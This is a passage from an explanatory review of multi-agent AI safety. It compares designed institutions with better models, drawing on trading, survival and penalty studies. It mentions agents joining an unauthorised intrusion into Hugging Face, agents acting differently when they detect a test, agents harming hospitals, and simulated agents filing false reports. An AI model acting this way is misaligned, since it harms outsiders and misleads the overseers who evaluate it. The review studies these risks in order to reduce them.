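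The trials may also give misleading results if agents respond to signs that they are in a simulation. More realistic tests reduce this problem, but a developer can't safely reproduce every severe failure.

Another gap is that Chen's limits count only losses within the group, not harm to outsiders. Agents that all survived by taking power from hospitals could meet these limits, so a developer would need a separate limit for harm to outsiders.

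Chen's formal model also covers only rules that depend on agents' remaining resources. A developer could run the same trials for lowest-contributor exclusion or a graduated penalty, but would need a new definition of exploitation. One option is to count how often the rule penalizes an agent that contributed its share.

### Designed institutions or better models

Törnberg argues that aligning each model with human intentions won't be enough to make groups of agents safe, and that groups also need well-designed institutions, the rules that determine how members interact. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues agree in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, arguing that individually aligned agents can still cause harm together when they share limited resources.

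Törnberg's main example is the OpenAI incident, in which about 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident could equally be used to argue for stronger isolation, or for models that refuse to join an intrusion. Törnberg's article contains no experiment, and Törnberg runs the scientific journal for AI agents that the article presents as an example of institutional design.

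Two studies from August 2026 provide more direct evidence. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the values and costs of four buyers and four sellers the same but changed the trading rules. The agents achieved 88.6 percent of the possible gains from trade when software collected all the bids and matched buyers with sellers, compared with 56.4 percent when they bargained in random pairs.

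The choice of model mattered almost as much as the choice of rules. Averaging Chupilkin's results over the five sets of rules gives 57 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81 percent for GPT-5, a gap of 24 points. The gap between the best and worst rules was 32 points. The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with central matching, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when agents arrived one at a time and could accept existing offers.

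In Chen's experiment, fatality varied more across models than across rules. Averaged over the five rules, it ranged from 11 percent for gpt-4.1-nano to 49 percent for gpt-5.1. Averaged over the seven models, it ranged from 9 percent under the all-or-nothing rule to 36 percent under the poorest-eliminated rule. Choosing a safer model could therefore help more than choosing a safer rule, but gpt-4.1-nano is less capable than gpt-5.1.

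*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared better rules with stronger models more systematically. In one task, agents had to combine 16 clues to find the right answer among 12. Under one set of rules, four agents received four clues each, and the system checked their reports and combined them in a shared table. An 8-billion-parameter model with these rules scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model without them, because the larger model never received some of the clues and couldn't work them out by reasoning.

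Some other rules were unnecessary for stronger models. Han tested rules that organised information into a form the agents could use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not benefit from them in any of three tasks, apparently because it could organise the information itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited somewhat, and DeepSeek V3.2 benefited a lot.

Han's test of penalties is the most relevant to consequence rules. Simulated agents could file false reports for private gain. Checking 10 percent of reports and penalizing false ones raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 percent. Without checks, giving the agents better information raised it only to about 40 percent. But when a check couldn't reveal whether a report was false, penalties had no effect, however severe, as the theory of individual fines predicts.

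Those dishonest agents were simple simulations. When Han put Llama and Mistral language models in the same position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there was no dishonesty for penalties to deter. Other models or higher stakes might produce different results, but a developer should check whether agents misbehave before adding a penalty that could create new hazards.

Many failures also have nothing to do with incentives. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as agents leaving out information or failing to ask for clarification. In their example, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight without naming the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses wrong. A penalty for booking the wrong flight would not have supplied the missing airport. They recommend that agents exchange structured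 forms instead of free text, so that the booking agent sees the empty field and asks.
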